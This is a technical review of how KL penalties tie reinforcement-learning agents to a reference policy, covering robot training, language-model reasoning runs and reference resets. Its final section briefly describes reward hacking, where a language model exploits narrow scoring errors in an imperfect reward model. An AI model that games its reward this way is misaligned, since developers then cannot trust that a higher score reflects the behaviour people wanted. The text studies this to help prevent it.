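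Some human influence remained after the anchor faded. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in simulation the method outperformed the demonstrations but kept their style. Hands trained with demonstrations also handled objects of unfamiliar size and weight better than hands trained on the manually designed reward alone. The agent had probably learned a human way of doing the task, and the reward did not favor a different one. DAPG became widely used, according to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), although a later method, AWAC, learned faster and from less data.

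In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained a student agent on a set of 3D video-game tasks, rewarding it for earning points and penalizing it for disagreeing with a teacher. The teacher was a smaller agent they had already trained, not a person. With a constant penalty, the student learned quickly but then got stuck near the teacher's level. When the penalty changed over time on the right schedule, the student far surpassed the teacher.

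The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* stalled without a penalty. The researchers used a penalty that decayed during training, but their ablation didn't test the decay itself. The starting policy mattered too. An agent that started from the general clone of human play earned a reward of about 13 and never learned to smelt iron, while one that started from a clone with extra training on early-game videos earned 25. An anchor can only preserve a skill that the clone has in some usable form, and the researchers think the general clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed.

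### How ANCHOR releases the agent

Cho and colleagues designed their method, ANCHOR, for robots that practice without access to their original recordings. The robot first learns from the recordings, and a frozen copy of the resulting policy, π₀, becomes the reference. During practice, the robot's policy π is trained to

maximize: average of Q(s,a) − βₜ · KL(π‖π₀),

where Q is the critic's current estimate and the average runs over situations from the robot's own practice. The penalty weight at step t is

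βₜ = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0).

The anchor's strength falls in a straight line from β₀ to zero at step T and stays there. In the main experiments, T was between 40,000 and 160,000 steps, out of 400,000 practice steps.

ANCHOR also weakens a second anchor, in the critic. The initial training makes the critic underrate actions that are missing from the recordings, which keeps the robot close to the recorded behavior. When practice begins, ANCHOR cuts this bias to a fifth of its strength in the kitchen tasks and removes it in the others.

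Lowering β in a straight line weakens the anchor unevenly. In the formula for the best penalized policy, an action's odds depend on exp(value/β), so each halving of β doubles the effect of a given advantage on the log-odds. If β starts at 1 and reaches zero at step 80,000, it is still 0.1 at step 72,000 and passes through every smaller value in the last 8,000 steps. An agent that needs a very low β before it will try a rare action therefore mostly has to wait until the end. Under DAPG's schedule, every halving takes the same number of updates. In practice, the straight-line schedule's effect is less sudden than the formula implies, because real networks take time to reach the policy it gives.

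### What the anchored phase costs

Cho and colleagues also derived a bound on the agent's regret, its total loss compared with the best possible policy. They divide practice into T₁ anchored steps followed by T₂ free ones:

regret ≤ T₁ · Δ + C · Σ √δₜ + R(T₂).

Δ is the gap between the best policy and the starting policy, so the first term is what the robot would lose by repeating its starting behavior throughout the anchored phase. In the second term, δₜ is the divergence that the anchor allows at step t, and C is a constant that depends on the task. This term bounds how much worse the robot could get by moving away from its starting policy. R(T₂) is the loss of an ordinary learner after the anchor is gone.

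The proof splits the robot's loss at each anchored step into two parts, the loss of the starting policy and any loss added by departing from it. The second part stays small under Cho and colleagues' assumption that a small change in policy leads to a proportionally small change in the situations the robot meets.

The first term is the reason to anchor a weak starting policy only briefly. The starting policy succeeded 29% of the time in one maze task and 70% in one kitchen task. If perfect success is possible in both, each anchored step adds 0.71 to the first term in the maze and 0.30 in the kitchen.

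The bound is a better guide to the harm from anchoring than to its benefit. It counts every departure from the starting policy as a possible loss, although the robot usually departs to improve. It also takes R(T₂) as given, so it has no term for how a protected start helps later learning. A penalty, unlike a hard limit, doesn't guarantee that the divergence stays below δₜ. Cho and colleagues offer the result as an interpretation, not as proof that training converges or that a particular schedule is best.

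### Fixed, fading and absent penalties

The main benchmark had six simulated tasks. A four-legged robot crossed two versions of a maze, a robot arm operated kitchen appliances in two more tasks, and a robot hand opened a door or turned a pen. The maze recordings came from a robot following commands to reach set goals, so they weren't human demonstrations. Each result is an average over five seeds. ANCHOR raised the average success rate from 46% to 96% over 400,000 steps, while the best of six other methods reached 84%. In the first 100,000 steps, ANCHOR's success rate dropped by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 37 for the method that reached 84%. On the door task, ANCHOR's success rate still fell from 26% to zero before recovering to 100%.

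Tuning may account for part of this advantage, because Cho and colleagues picked the best of 18 settings of ANCHOR for each task. However, they also tried one untuned schedule on four other tasks, using a different kind of policy and penalizing the distance between actions instead of KL. The anchor raised final success from 25% to 92% for a humanoid robot in a maze and from 8% to 40% for a four-legged robot playing soccer. It made no difference to the final results on the other two tasks.

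To test the schedule, the researchers compared ANCHOR with a penalty fixed at β₀ and with no penalty, on three of the six tasks with the usual five seeds. Without a penalty, success collapsed early on all three. The fixed penalty prevented much of the collapse but could limit final performance, especially in one of the mazes and one of the kitchen tasks, where the starting policy wasn't strong.

Exact figures are available for a related experiment, which replaced the KL penalty with a cloning loss on the original recordings and also used five seeds. "Drop" is the largest fall in success during the first 100,000 steps, in percentage points.

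| Anchor | Kitchen: drop | Kitchen: final success | Pen: drop | Pen: final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cloning loss, fixed | 68 | 96% | 57 | 97% |
| Weak cloning loss, fading to zero | 69 | 99% | 62 | 95% |
| Strong cloning loss, fixed | 22 | 57% | 7 | 93% |
| Strong cloning loss, fading to zero | 11 | 99% | 15 | 98% |
| ANCHOR | 6 | 100% | 14 | 100% |

The weak loss gave little protection, and fading it made little difference. The strong loss gave much more protection, but in the kitchen it had to fade for the robot to improve. In a maze, though, the strong fading loss led to a larger drop than the weak one and a final success rate of 85% instead of 94%, so an anchor can be too strong early on even if it fades later.

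How much the penalty helps also depends on the starting policy. Cho and colleagues tested starting policies of different quality on the pen task and one kitchen task, with three seeds each. The penalty made the early drop much smaller for strong policies but made little difference for weak ones, partly because an agent that rarely succeeds has little success to lose. In a separate five-seed comparison on that kitchen task, adding the penalty cut the drop from 57 points to 3. On the door task, where the starting policy was weak, the drop was 5 points without the penalty and 7 with it.

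ANCHOR failed on two more tasks. In a larger maze, the researchers stretched the schedule over all 400,000 steps, and the robot finished worse than it started. Keeping the penalties constant gave a higher success rate during much of practice but no significant improvement at the end. In the other task, a robot hand had to pick up an object and move it. The starting policy almost never succeeded, so the researchers set β to zero from the beginning, and the success rate stayed near zero with every method they tried. The robot didn't find a better behavior in either task, and an anchor that only preserves old behavior can't provide one.

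### Anchors that stay on

A penalty that never fades can work well if the clone is already good. Palenicek and colleagues kept β constant in 11 simulated manipulation tasks. They also trained the critic on the demonstrations before practice, so that it would initially be roughly consistent with the clone. When they replaced the penalty with a general incentive to act randomly, the agents completely unlearned the clone's behavior in six tasks and never recovered. In the other five, the clone had a low success rate, and the agents managed without the penalty.

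Palenicek and colleagues then varied β on three tasks in which the clone was weak. Lower values caused a larger drop at the start of practice but allowed more improvement later. Annealing is meant to avoid this tradeoff, but they didn't test it and suggest adaptive schedules as future work.

Their clone is also unusual in that its predictions become nearly random in situations far from the demonstrations, so the penalty there encourages the agent to explore rather than imitate a bad guess. The anchor is therefore strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere, without any schedule. This is another way to address the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues described in clones. The design clearly helped in six of the 11 tasks compared with an ordinary network. In a difficult block-stacking task, the agent improved on its clone by only 10%, though it was the only tested method that succeeded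 at all.

An early anchor can be useful even without human data. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, each drone first learned skills such as passing and attacking from detailed rewards, then refined them in full games with a penalty for departing from the skills it had already learned. Only the moderate penalty weight, 0.0001, worked well.

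The researchers attribute the failure without a penalty to the reward in full games, which came mainly from winning and hitting the ball and was too sparse to guide a controller that issues 50 commands a second. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty was so strong that the drones rigidly repeated their old movements, and their errors built up. A strong penalty that faded might have worked better than either, but the experiment only compared constant weights.

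### Physical robots

The best recent evidence of real robots outperforming their operators comes from Lei and colleagues, who trained robots on eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring and loading an orange juicer. The robots succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes and were as fast as expert operators or faster. The operators worked by remote control, which slows people down, so the robots may not have been faster than a person using their own hands. The longest test of a single task was 250 episodes, and a perfect record over that many is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. Under altered conditions, such as changed surfaces or objects, a policy succeeded about 90% of the time without further training.

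These robots started from a clone of the operators, but the training method, as Lei and colleagues describe it, only keeps the policy close to its own recent version by limiting the size of each update, with no penalty for moving away from the clone. The robots learned mostly from recordings of their own attempts, and the method used estimates from stored data to decide whether to accept an update. This stage raised average success to 92%, from 68% for the better of two cloning methods. A short period of live practice then dealt with the remaining rare failures. The reward included a small penalty for every time step, which encouraged the robots to become faster than their operators.

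Another way to get past slow demonstrations is to edit them. *RePace* (2026) sped up the recordings before training a robot arm to imitate them. The policy trained on the original recordings took an average of 41.6 seconds to stack cups successfully, while the one trained on the faster recordings took 21.4. Across three tasks, the faster policy succeeded in 65 of 96 trials, compared with 69 for the original. These results don't show whether the arm was faster than its operators, but the policy became almost twice as fast at stacking cups without a weaker tie to the data. If the demonstrations are flawed only in their speed, a developer may be better off correcting them than annealing the anchor.

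### Clocks and measurements

In ANCHOR's schedule, β depends only on the number of steps taken. A developer can instead use measurements of the agent to decide when to loosen the anchor. The Q-filter does this separately for each situation, and DAPG does it in part by scaling the imitation term to the current advantage.

The most direct comparison comes from Schmitt and colleagues. For the measured schedule, they used population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. The algorithm periodically compares each agent's score with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent's score is significantly better, the first agent receives a copy of its network weights and settings. The algorithm also makes small random changes to the settings, including the weight on the teacher, so teacher weights that lead to good scores tend to spread. This works like a fork test repeated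 throughout training. Scores are scaled so that human performance is 100, and the teacher scored 39.7.

| Weight on the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
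| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Set by measurement | 39.4 | 56.9 |

The best clock beat the measured schedule by about four points, but the measured schedule was slightly better than the average of the six clocks. Two of the clocks did a little worse than having no teacher. Measurement is therefore a safer choice for a developer who can't try several schedules. Each score is an average over the best three agents in a population, so small differences may be due to chance.

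Timing mattered less for ANCHOR. Moderate changes to β₀ and T left its final results about the same, although in a two-seed check on the pen task, the early drop was 35 points with a 40,000-step schedule and 18 with a 160,000-step one. A developer with a similar robot could probably start with a schedule based on step count and lengthen it if success falls sharply early on.

Measurements can also be a poor guide to when to loosen the anchor. After 1 billion frames, every student with a teacher scored between 39 and 41, including the one whose teacher later held it back by almost 20 points. A rule that loosened the anchor only when the score showed an immediate benefit would have had almost no evidence to use. Triggers based on the critic are risky because the critic is least reliable at the start, when loosening too soon does the most damage. Cho and colleagues could not predict collapses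 from the critic, which suggests that such a trigger could miss them.

A measured schedule has a clearer advantage when some of the guidance is bad. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues gave the student a separate teacher for each task, and one of them had never learned its task. The measured schedule quickly cut that teacher's weight to zero, which a time-based schedule shared by all the teachers could not have done. Over the full set of tasks, however, separate weights were hardly better than a single measured one.

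Population-based training is impractical on a physical robot because it needs many copies practicing at once. Checking each update against stored data, as Lei and colleagues did, is more practical for a single robot. The policy then moves away from the clone only as fast as the resulting estimates support, though those estimates can be wrong. Cho and colleagues also leave adaptive schedules to future work, suggesting that they be based on the agent's uncertainty, the reliability of its critic or its measured drift from the reference.

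## Training language models without the penalty

Many developers of language models set β to zero from the first step instead of annealing the penalty, at least when a program can check the model's answers.

### Rewards that a program can check

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model learns mostly from answers that resemble the reference's. If the chatbot moves far from the reference, its answers no longer resemble those, and a high score is weaker evidence that people would prefer them. The KL penalty keeps the chatbot close enough to the reference that the scores stay fairly reliable.

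A program can check a model's math by comparing the final answer with the known one, and its code by running tests. These checks work equally well when the model's reasoning is strange, so an anchor is less necessary to guard against a faulty reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. To make the check dependable, the developers had a language model rewrite math problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c.

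Fixed rules for checking answers can still fail in unusual cases, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model. One team responded by having language models judge the answers, which makes part of the reward learned again.

Many of these developers use GRPO or a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group:

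advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The original version of GRPO also subtracts β times the KL divergence.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strong a given β is. With rewards of 0 and 1, it doubles the weight of the reward on a question the model answers correctly half the time, and roughly quadruples it on one the model gets right once in 16 attempts. But if all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty is left, and it pulls the model back toward the reference on a question the model has mastered. This happens about 19% of the time when the model's success rate on a question is 90%, and 85% of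 the time when it is 99%. A fixed β therefore has more influence as the model improves, unless developers discard such groups, as those of DAPO and the Skywork models do.

### DAPO's argument

The DAPO developers argue that training on human preferences is meant to change a model's behavior while keeping the model close to its starting point. A model learning to reason at length can move far from that point, so they consider the penalty unnecessary and leave it out.

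Meng and colleagues found that a DAPO model kept drifting further from its base throughout training. But the fact that the model moved that far without the penalty doesn't show that it had to in order to improve. The argument also assumes that whatever raises the reward is a real improvement, which is more plausible for whole-number math answers than for most tasks.

DAPO's experiments don't test the conclusion. Its developers started with plain GRPO, which scored 30% on AIME 2024, and reached 50% by adding five techniques one after another, none of which was removing the penalty. The largest gain, eight points, came with the last technique, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. The final result shows that Qwen2.5-32B can go from nearly 0% to 50% without a penalty. With half as many training steps, DAPO also beat DeepSeek's run on the same base model, which scored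 47%. How well the recipe would have worked with a small β is unknown.

### Runs that did as well or better without it

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a test of this conclusion. The Skywork team trained a model with 7 billion parameters at β = 0.001, then continued from the resulting checkpoint twice, once with the same β and once with β = 0. This second stage allowed answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. With the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly toward zero and the AIME 2024 score did not improve significantly. The team used β = 0 in every stage for the models it released.

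Even a β of 0.001 could hold back a long answer if the gains from reasoning training come from many small choices. A penalty that small would barely restrain a single choice that raised the success rate by one percentage point. In the formula for the best penalized policy, that choice's odds would be multiplied by hundreds of millions, if GRPO also doubled the reward's weight. But Meng and colleagues needed about 280 changed tokens per answer to raise accuracy from 8% to 45%, or roughly 0.13 points per token. Under the same assumptions, an advantage of that size multiplies a token's odds by only about 14, so a token that the reference picks 1% of the time would rise to about 12%. This is a rough illustration, since tokens don't contribute equally or independently.

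DeepSeek had made the Skywork models' starting models by fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1, so the demonstrator was another language model. The largest Skywork model also overtook its demonstrator. It scored 82.2% on AIME 2024, while Zhang and colleagues' survey lists 72.6% for its starting model and 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less than one problem out of 30, and many parts of the training recipe contributed to it, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty.

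In a smaller experiment, removing the penalty made little difference. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps with three rewards, each with β = 0.001 and with β = 0. The first reward counted only correct answers. The second added a bonus for answers shorter than the group's average. The third added a score, computed by the model itself, for how much more predictable the question made an answer. This score favors concise, relevant answers. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math problems and average answer length.

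| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Tokens, β = 0.001 | Tokens, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.4% | 54.0% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-computed score | 54.1% | 53.3% | 602 | 560 |

All of these are far above the untrained model's 41.5%. With the correctness reward, about two thirds of the 0.6-point gain from removing the penalty came from one of the five problem sets. The penalized model did better on old AIME problems, by three questions out of 933. The results have no margins of error, and differences this small could easily change in a second training run.

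With the self-computed score, removing the penalty lowered accuracy and shortened the answers. Han and colleagues think this score outweighed correctness in the combined reward. If so, a model without the penalty would shorten its answers further and lose some accuracy. That fits the idea that an anchor matters more when the reward is imperfect, but a difference of 0.8 points is weak support.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. They rewarded the models for finding the word and for each question that made them more confident in it. The KL penalty had no noticeable effect on how training progressed. They measured this by success on the words used in training, so the penalty could still have affected play with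 new words. The weight on the confidence reward mattered far more, and training collapsed when that weight was 0.5 or higher.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project in the survey, also found that large-scale training could work without the penalty. In that project, the penalty considerably limited the growth in answer length. This could be a drawback, because models often write longer answers as their reasoning improves, which gives them room to check and revise their work.

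### Runs that needed an anchor

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the clearest case of a run that collapsed without the penalty (β = 0) and worked with a small one. The researchers trained small Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos, such as how far apart two objects in a room are. With β = 0.0001, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test rose from 23.3 to 35.4.

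The published evidence for the collapse is a curve of the *format reward*, which the model earned for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The curve comes from a different setup than the best version of the model, which had no format reward because the researchers had asked it for short answers without written reasoning. The researchers don't compare test scores with and without the penalty. They suggest that the penalty may be needed only for this kind of problem.

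In a second case, training did harm even with a penalty, and did more harm when the penalty was weaker. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a picture taken somewhere in a simulated home. The model had to move and turn until its view matched the picture exactly, then stop. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on routes generated by a planning program, with written explanations for each step, and then applied reinforcement learning.

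| Training | Tasks completed | Stops at the wrong view |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

The last column shows how often the model was at the wrong view when it decided to stop. Li and colleagues report no completion rate for β = 0, so this experiment tests a weaker anchor rather than no anchor. Of the three options, skipping this stage of reinforcement learning worked best.

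Much of the damage came from the reward. At each step, the model received nearly the full reward for choosing the planner's action, which a program could check perfectly. After training at β = 0.01, the model matched the planner on 72% of single steps but completed only 9.4% of tasks. If one mistake ruined an attempt and mistakes were independent, a 72% match rate would give about a 7% chance of finishing an eight-step route. The model had also trained only on situations along the planner's routes, so it never learned to recover after leaving one.

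When the researchers instead rewarded progress and success over a whole attempt, the model did not get worse. A stronger fine-tuned model went from 50.8% to 51.4% at β = 0.01, a gain of three tasks out of 500. A model with no fine-tuning went from 0% to 26.2%. The stronger model also had access to its observations from earlier steps and was trained at a tenth of the learning rate, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

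The demonstrator in this task was far better than the model. The planner knew the target's exact position and always took a shortest route, and five human volunteers completed 93% of a 100-task sample. A model this far below its demonstrators can still get much worse by drifting away from the behavior it copied.

### What separates the cases

The quality of the reward is the best-supported explanation. In the runs that did better without a penalty, the model was rewarded for a correct final answer, which was what the developers wanted. In the viewpoint task, the reward was a poor substitute for completing the task. In Han and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell only when the reward included the model's own score. Twenty Questions fits this explanation less well, because its reward also included a measure of the model's confidence and the penalty still made no visible difference. However,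 that measure referred to the correct word, so raising it may have stayed close to the real goal.

The decision to drop the penalty should therefore depend on whether a model that maximizes the checked quantity will also do what the developers want. A reliable check isn't enough, because a program could check the planner's next move as reliably as a math answer.

The strength of the starting model may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Skywork's model could already solve many competition problems at the start, while the video model that needed a penalty started at 23.3. Yet DAPO's base model started near zero on AIME and trained well without a penalty. It was about 16 times larger than the smaller video model and had probably already learned much of the necessary mathematics, even though it rarely produced a correct answer. A low starting score is therefore a poor guide to whether a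 model needs a penalty.

Both using a penalty and leaving it out can do more harm in a long training run than in a short one. Han and colleagues' 500 steps may have been too few for β = 0.001 to hold the model back much, whereas Skywork's penalty caused problems in a second stage. But in the image-reasoning experiments in *APO*, the model without a penalty led for most of training and then declined. So even if β makes no difference in a short run, it may still make one in a long run.

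None of these experiments varied the reward, the starting model and the length of training separately, so their effects can't be told apart. A developer could isolate the effect of the reward by starting four runs from the same checkpoint, two with a good reward and two with a poor one, and using a penalty in one run of each pair. If the reward is what matters, the penalty should help mainly in the pair with the poor reward.

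### The anchors that remain

A model trained at β = 0 still has anchors. It starts from the reference's weights, and developers usually change those weights slowly. DAPO's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was one millionth. The video and Twenty Questions teams used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA restricts the kinds of changes training can make, but it didn't prevent the collapse in the video experiments.

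GRPO also *clips* its updates. For each token in a batch of answers, it compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, GRPO stops rewarding further increases until the next batch. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2% per batch, while the limit doesn't restrict a token at 90%, since a 20% increase would take it past 100%.

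DAPO found that this limit held back unusual tokens and raised it to 28%, and its AIME score rose from 36% to 38%. It kept the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would have let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. DAPO therefore tested loosening an anchor, but that anchor was the clip, not the penalty.

Clipping limits how much a model changes in each round, but it doesn't tie the model to its starting point, because the limit applies to change from the latest version. If a token's probability can rise by 28% per round, it could go from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds. A token with a 1 in 10,000 chance, like AlphaGo's move 37, could reach 50% in 35 rounds. With the usual 20% limit, the same changes would take 22 and 47 rounds. These figures assume that the token appears in good answers in every round, which is unlikely for the rarer one. Over hundreds of rounds, clipping puts almost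 no limit on where the model can end up. It helps keep training stable, but it can't replace a penalty for preserving behavior that the reward doesn't measure.

### What developers do

By May 2025, developers had succeeded both with and without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues list DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that left it out and still performed well. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. Light-R1's 14-billion-parameter model reached 74.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 69.7% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. These projects started from different models and used different data, so their scores don't show which choice was better.

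The penalty was still in use in 2026, when Li and colleagues kept it at β = 0.01 even in their successful runs with whole-attempt rewards. Their choice makes sense for a model that still depends heavily on what it copied, but they didn't test those runs without the penalty.

A developer training one model on several kinds of task can use a different β for each. The results support a β at or near zero for math problems with reliable answer checks, and a positive β where the reward comes from a learned model or a rough substitute. Because all the tasks update the same weights, training on math at β = 0 could still change how the model talks to people, so the developer would have to test conversation as well as math. When the penalty helps early on but later pulls the model back toward the reference, as in the Skywork run, the developer can also keep β and replace the reference with a recent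 copy of the model, as DeepSeek did for R1.

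## Moving the reference policy instead of removing it

Developers can keep the penalty but replace an outdated reference policy with a recent copy of the agent, then continue training. This is called a *reference reset*. The penalty then limits how far the agent moves from its own recent behavior.

### How a reset works

Developers train the agent with the original reference until progress stops near the best policy for the chosen β. They then freeze a copy of the agent and make it the new reference. This resets the divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer pulls the agent back and the reward can change its behavior again. They repeat this whenever progress stops, or after a fixed number of steps.

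If each phase of training reaches the best penalized policy, phase k multiplies every action's probability by the usual exponential factor and rescales:

πₖ(a) ∝ πₖ₋₁(a) · exp( r(a)/β ).

Applying the same formula to every earlier phase, back to the original reference π₀, gives

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( k · r(a)/β ).

This is also the best policy for a single run with a penalty weight of β/k. In the Go example, people play the best move once in 10,000 times, and it raises the chance of winning by 0.05. With β = 0.05 and a reset after each phase, the ideal results are:

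| Phases completed | How often the agent plays the move | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the human model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.12 | 5.7 |

The agent ends up with the same policy that one run at β = 0.005 would have produced, but it never moves more than about 0.12 nats in a single phase. If real training always found the ideal policy, resets would just be a slower way of lowering β.

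### Losing the best answer along the way

Real training can go wrong on the way to the ideal policy. To study how, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model's *response coverage*:

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of giving a best answer).

For one question, C is the average number of answers the model must write to get a best one, so a lower C is better. If C is 6, a model that tries 26 times will find a best answer about 99% of the time.

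Huang and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient, the method from which PPO and GRPO developed, can ruin good coverage even while the reward rises. Policy gradient changes each answer's score in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward).

A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a good answer (reward 0.9) 50% of the time, and each of 40 wrong answers (reward 0) 1% of the time. After one update with a step size of 0.2, the average reward rises from 0.550 to 0.557 and the good answer's probability rises from 50% to 50.9%, but the best answer's probability falls from 10% to 9.9%. As the best answer gets rarer, its updates shrink, so it may take a very long time to recover.

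In the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, C is at most 6 for the original model. Before training reaches a policy within ε of the best possible reward, C grows exponentially in 1/√ε, and so does the number of training steps needed. They call this *coverage collapse*. It happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

A penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. To get within ε of the best reward, the agent needs a β of roughly ε or less, and a penalty that weak barely changes when an answer disappears. Dropping an answer that the original model gives one time in six adds only 0.18 nats, a penalty of 0.0018 at β = 0.01. At that β, the answer would have to become about 150 times rarer than in the original model before the penalty added 0.05 to the reward for giving it. A much larger β would counter the loss sooner, but would keep the agent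 well short of the best policy.

Resets allow a large β without this limit. In an ideal phase, the best answer's probability grows by a larger factor than any worse answer's, so it never falls. Because a strong penalty also puts the phase's target close to the reference, ordinary gradient steps can find it before coverage deteriorates. If every phase is exact, the shortfall from the best possible reward after k phases is at most

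β · ln(C) / k,

where C is the original model's coverage.

Real phases are never exact, so Huang and colleagues also work out how much error the method can tolerate. With a C of 6 and 20 phases, their guarantee requires every phase to end within about 0.0000016 nats of its ideal policy. If every phase does, then for at least three quarters of questions, no phase reduces the chance of a best answer below half its value in the original model. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so resets may still work when training misses the target. However, the target is far too strict for a developer to check.

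The theory has other limits. The collapse result covers one constructed problem with a single question, so it shows that collapse is possible but not that it is common in language models. The guarantees for complete training algorithms treat a whole answer as one action, and most assume a simplified model that only learns new weights on fixed features. The theory also assumes the reward is correct.

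Resetting the reference may only be faster when the required accuracy is high. Ignoring constants, the number of steps grows like exp(1/√ε) with a fixed reference and like 1/ε³ with resets. At ε = 0.01, the exponential is smaller, about 22,000 against a million. At ε = 0.001, it is much larger, about 50 trillion against a billion. In a small simulation on a version of the constructed problem, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau.

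Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty and thorough training between resets. They note that many developers take only one to four gradient steps per batch and either leave out the penalty or use it as if the reference were fixed.

### Resets in long training runs

NVIDIA researchers used resets in ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, and describe their experience in *Scaling Up RL*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length and trained it on about 136,000 problems in math, coding, science, logic and instruction following. When the penalty came to dominate the loss, they replaced the reference policy instead of removing the penalty.

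The researchers reset the reference policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving, not on a fixed schedule. In the clearest case, extending the first run sharply lowered scores on coding problems. After a reset, the next run used the same settings and its validation scores continued to improve. Training took eight runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, and raised average scores by about 15 percentage points in math and 14 in coding.

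The effect of the resets is hard to isolate because each one also cleared the *optimizer state*, the running averages that training uses to scale its updates, and the researchers never tested the two changes separately. Later runs also changed the training data, the reward or the number of answers per question. ProRL set β to 0.0001, so it doesn't test the strong penalty that Huang and colleagues recommend.

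DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference policy while training R1. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that a model trained for thousands of steps can move far from its initial reference, and that they wanted to balance exploration against stability. Huang and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 also updated their reference during training.

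*ARMOR* trained math models until their validation scores peaked, then continued training from the best checkpoint, which also became the reference. It anchored the models with correct answers from the reference rather than a KL penalty. For each question, it added one such answer to the model's own new answers, so training kept reinforcing at least one known solution. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak score than never resetting it.

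With this method, a model based on Qwen3-8B improved from 37.0% to 48.1% on AIME 2024 and from 28.1% to 34.5% on AIME 2025. The 2025 score is better evidence because the researchers chose checkpoints by their 2024 scores. The share of problems the model solved within 16 attempts, a rough check on coverage, rose slightly from 70.6% to 72.2% across three math tests.

Resetting the reference policy once with an ordinary KL penalty was not enough in the same project. With the best checkpoint as the reference, β values up to 0.1 only delayed the fall in validation scores, and a much stronger penalty prevented improvement. Using the original base model as the reference led to rapid deterioration. Resetting the reference repeatedly might have made the KL penalty work better, but the experiments on reset intervals all used the added answers.

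The choice of checkpoint also matters. ARMOR improved a model even when training resumed after the model's scores had collapsed, but the model reached a clearly higher peak when training resumed from its best checkpoint. A developer who resets because scores have fallen should therefore go back to a checkpoint from before the fall instead of copying the latest model.

### Staying where the reward model is accurate

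*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a different reason why resets might work when the reward comes from an imperfect scorer. A reward model may give one oddly formatted answer a very high score and score nearly identical answers much lower. People rarely judge such similar answers so differently, so a narrow peak in the reward is probably an error. An agent on a broad plateau, where similar answers earn similar scores, is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

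To steer training toward plateaus, the researchers

maximize: expected reward − γ · ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the network's weights, and γ sets the strength of the new term. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. This *gradient regularization* involves no reference policy, so the agent can move as far from its starting point as it likes.

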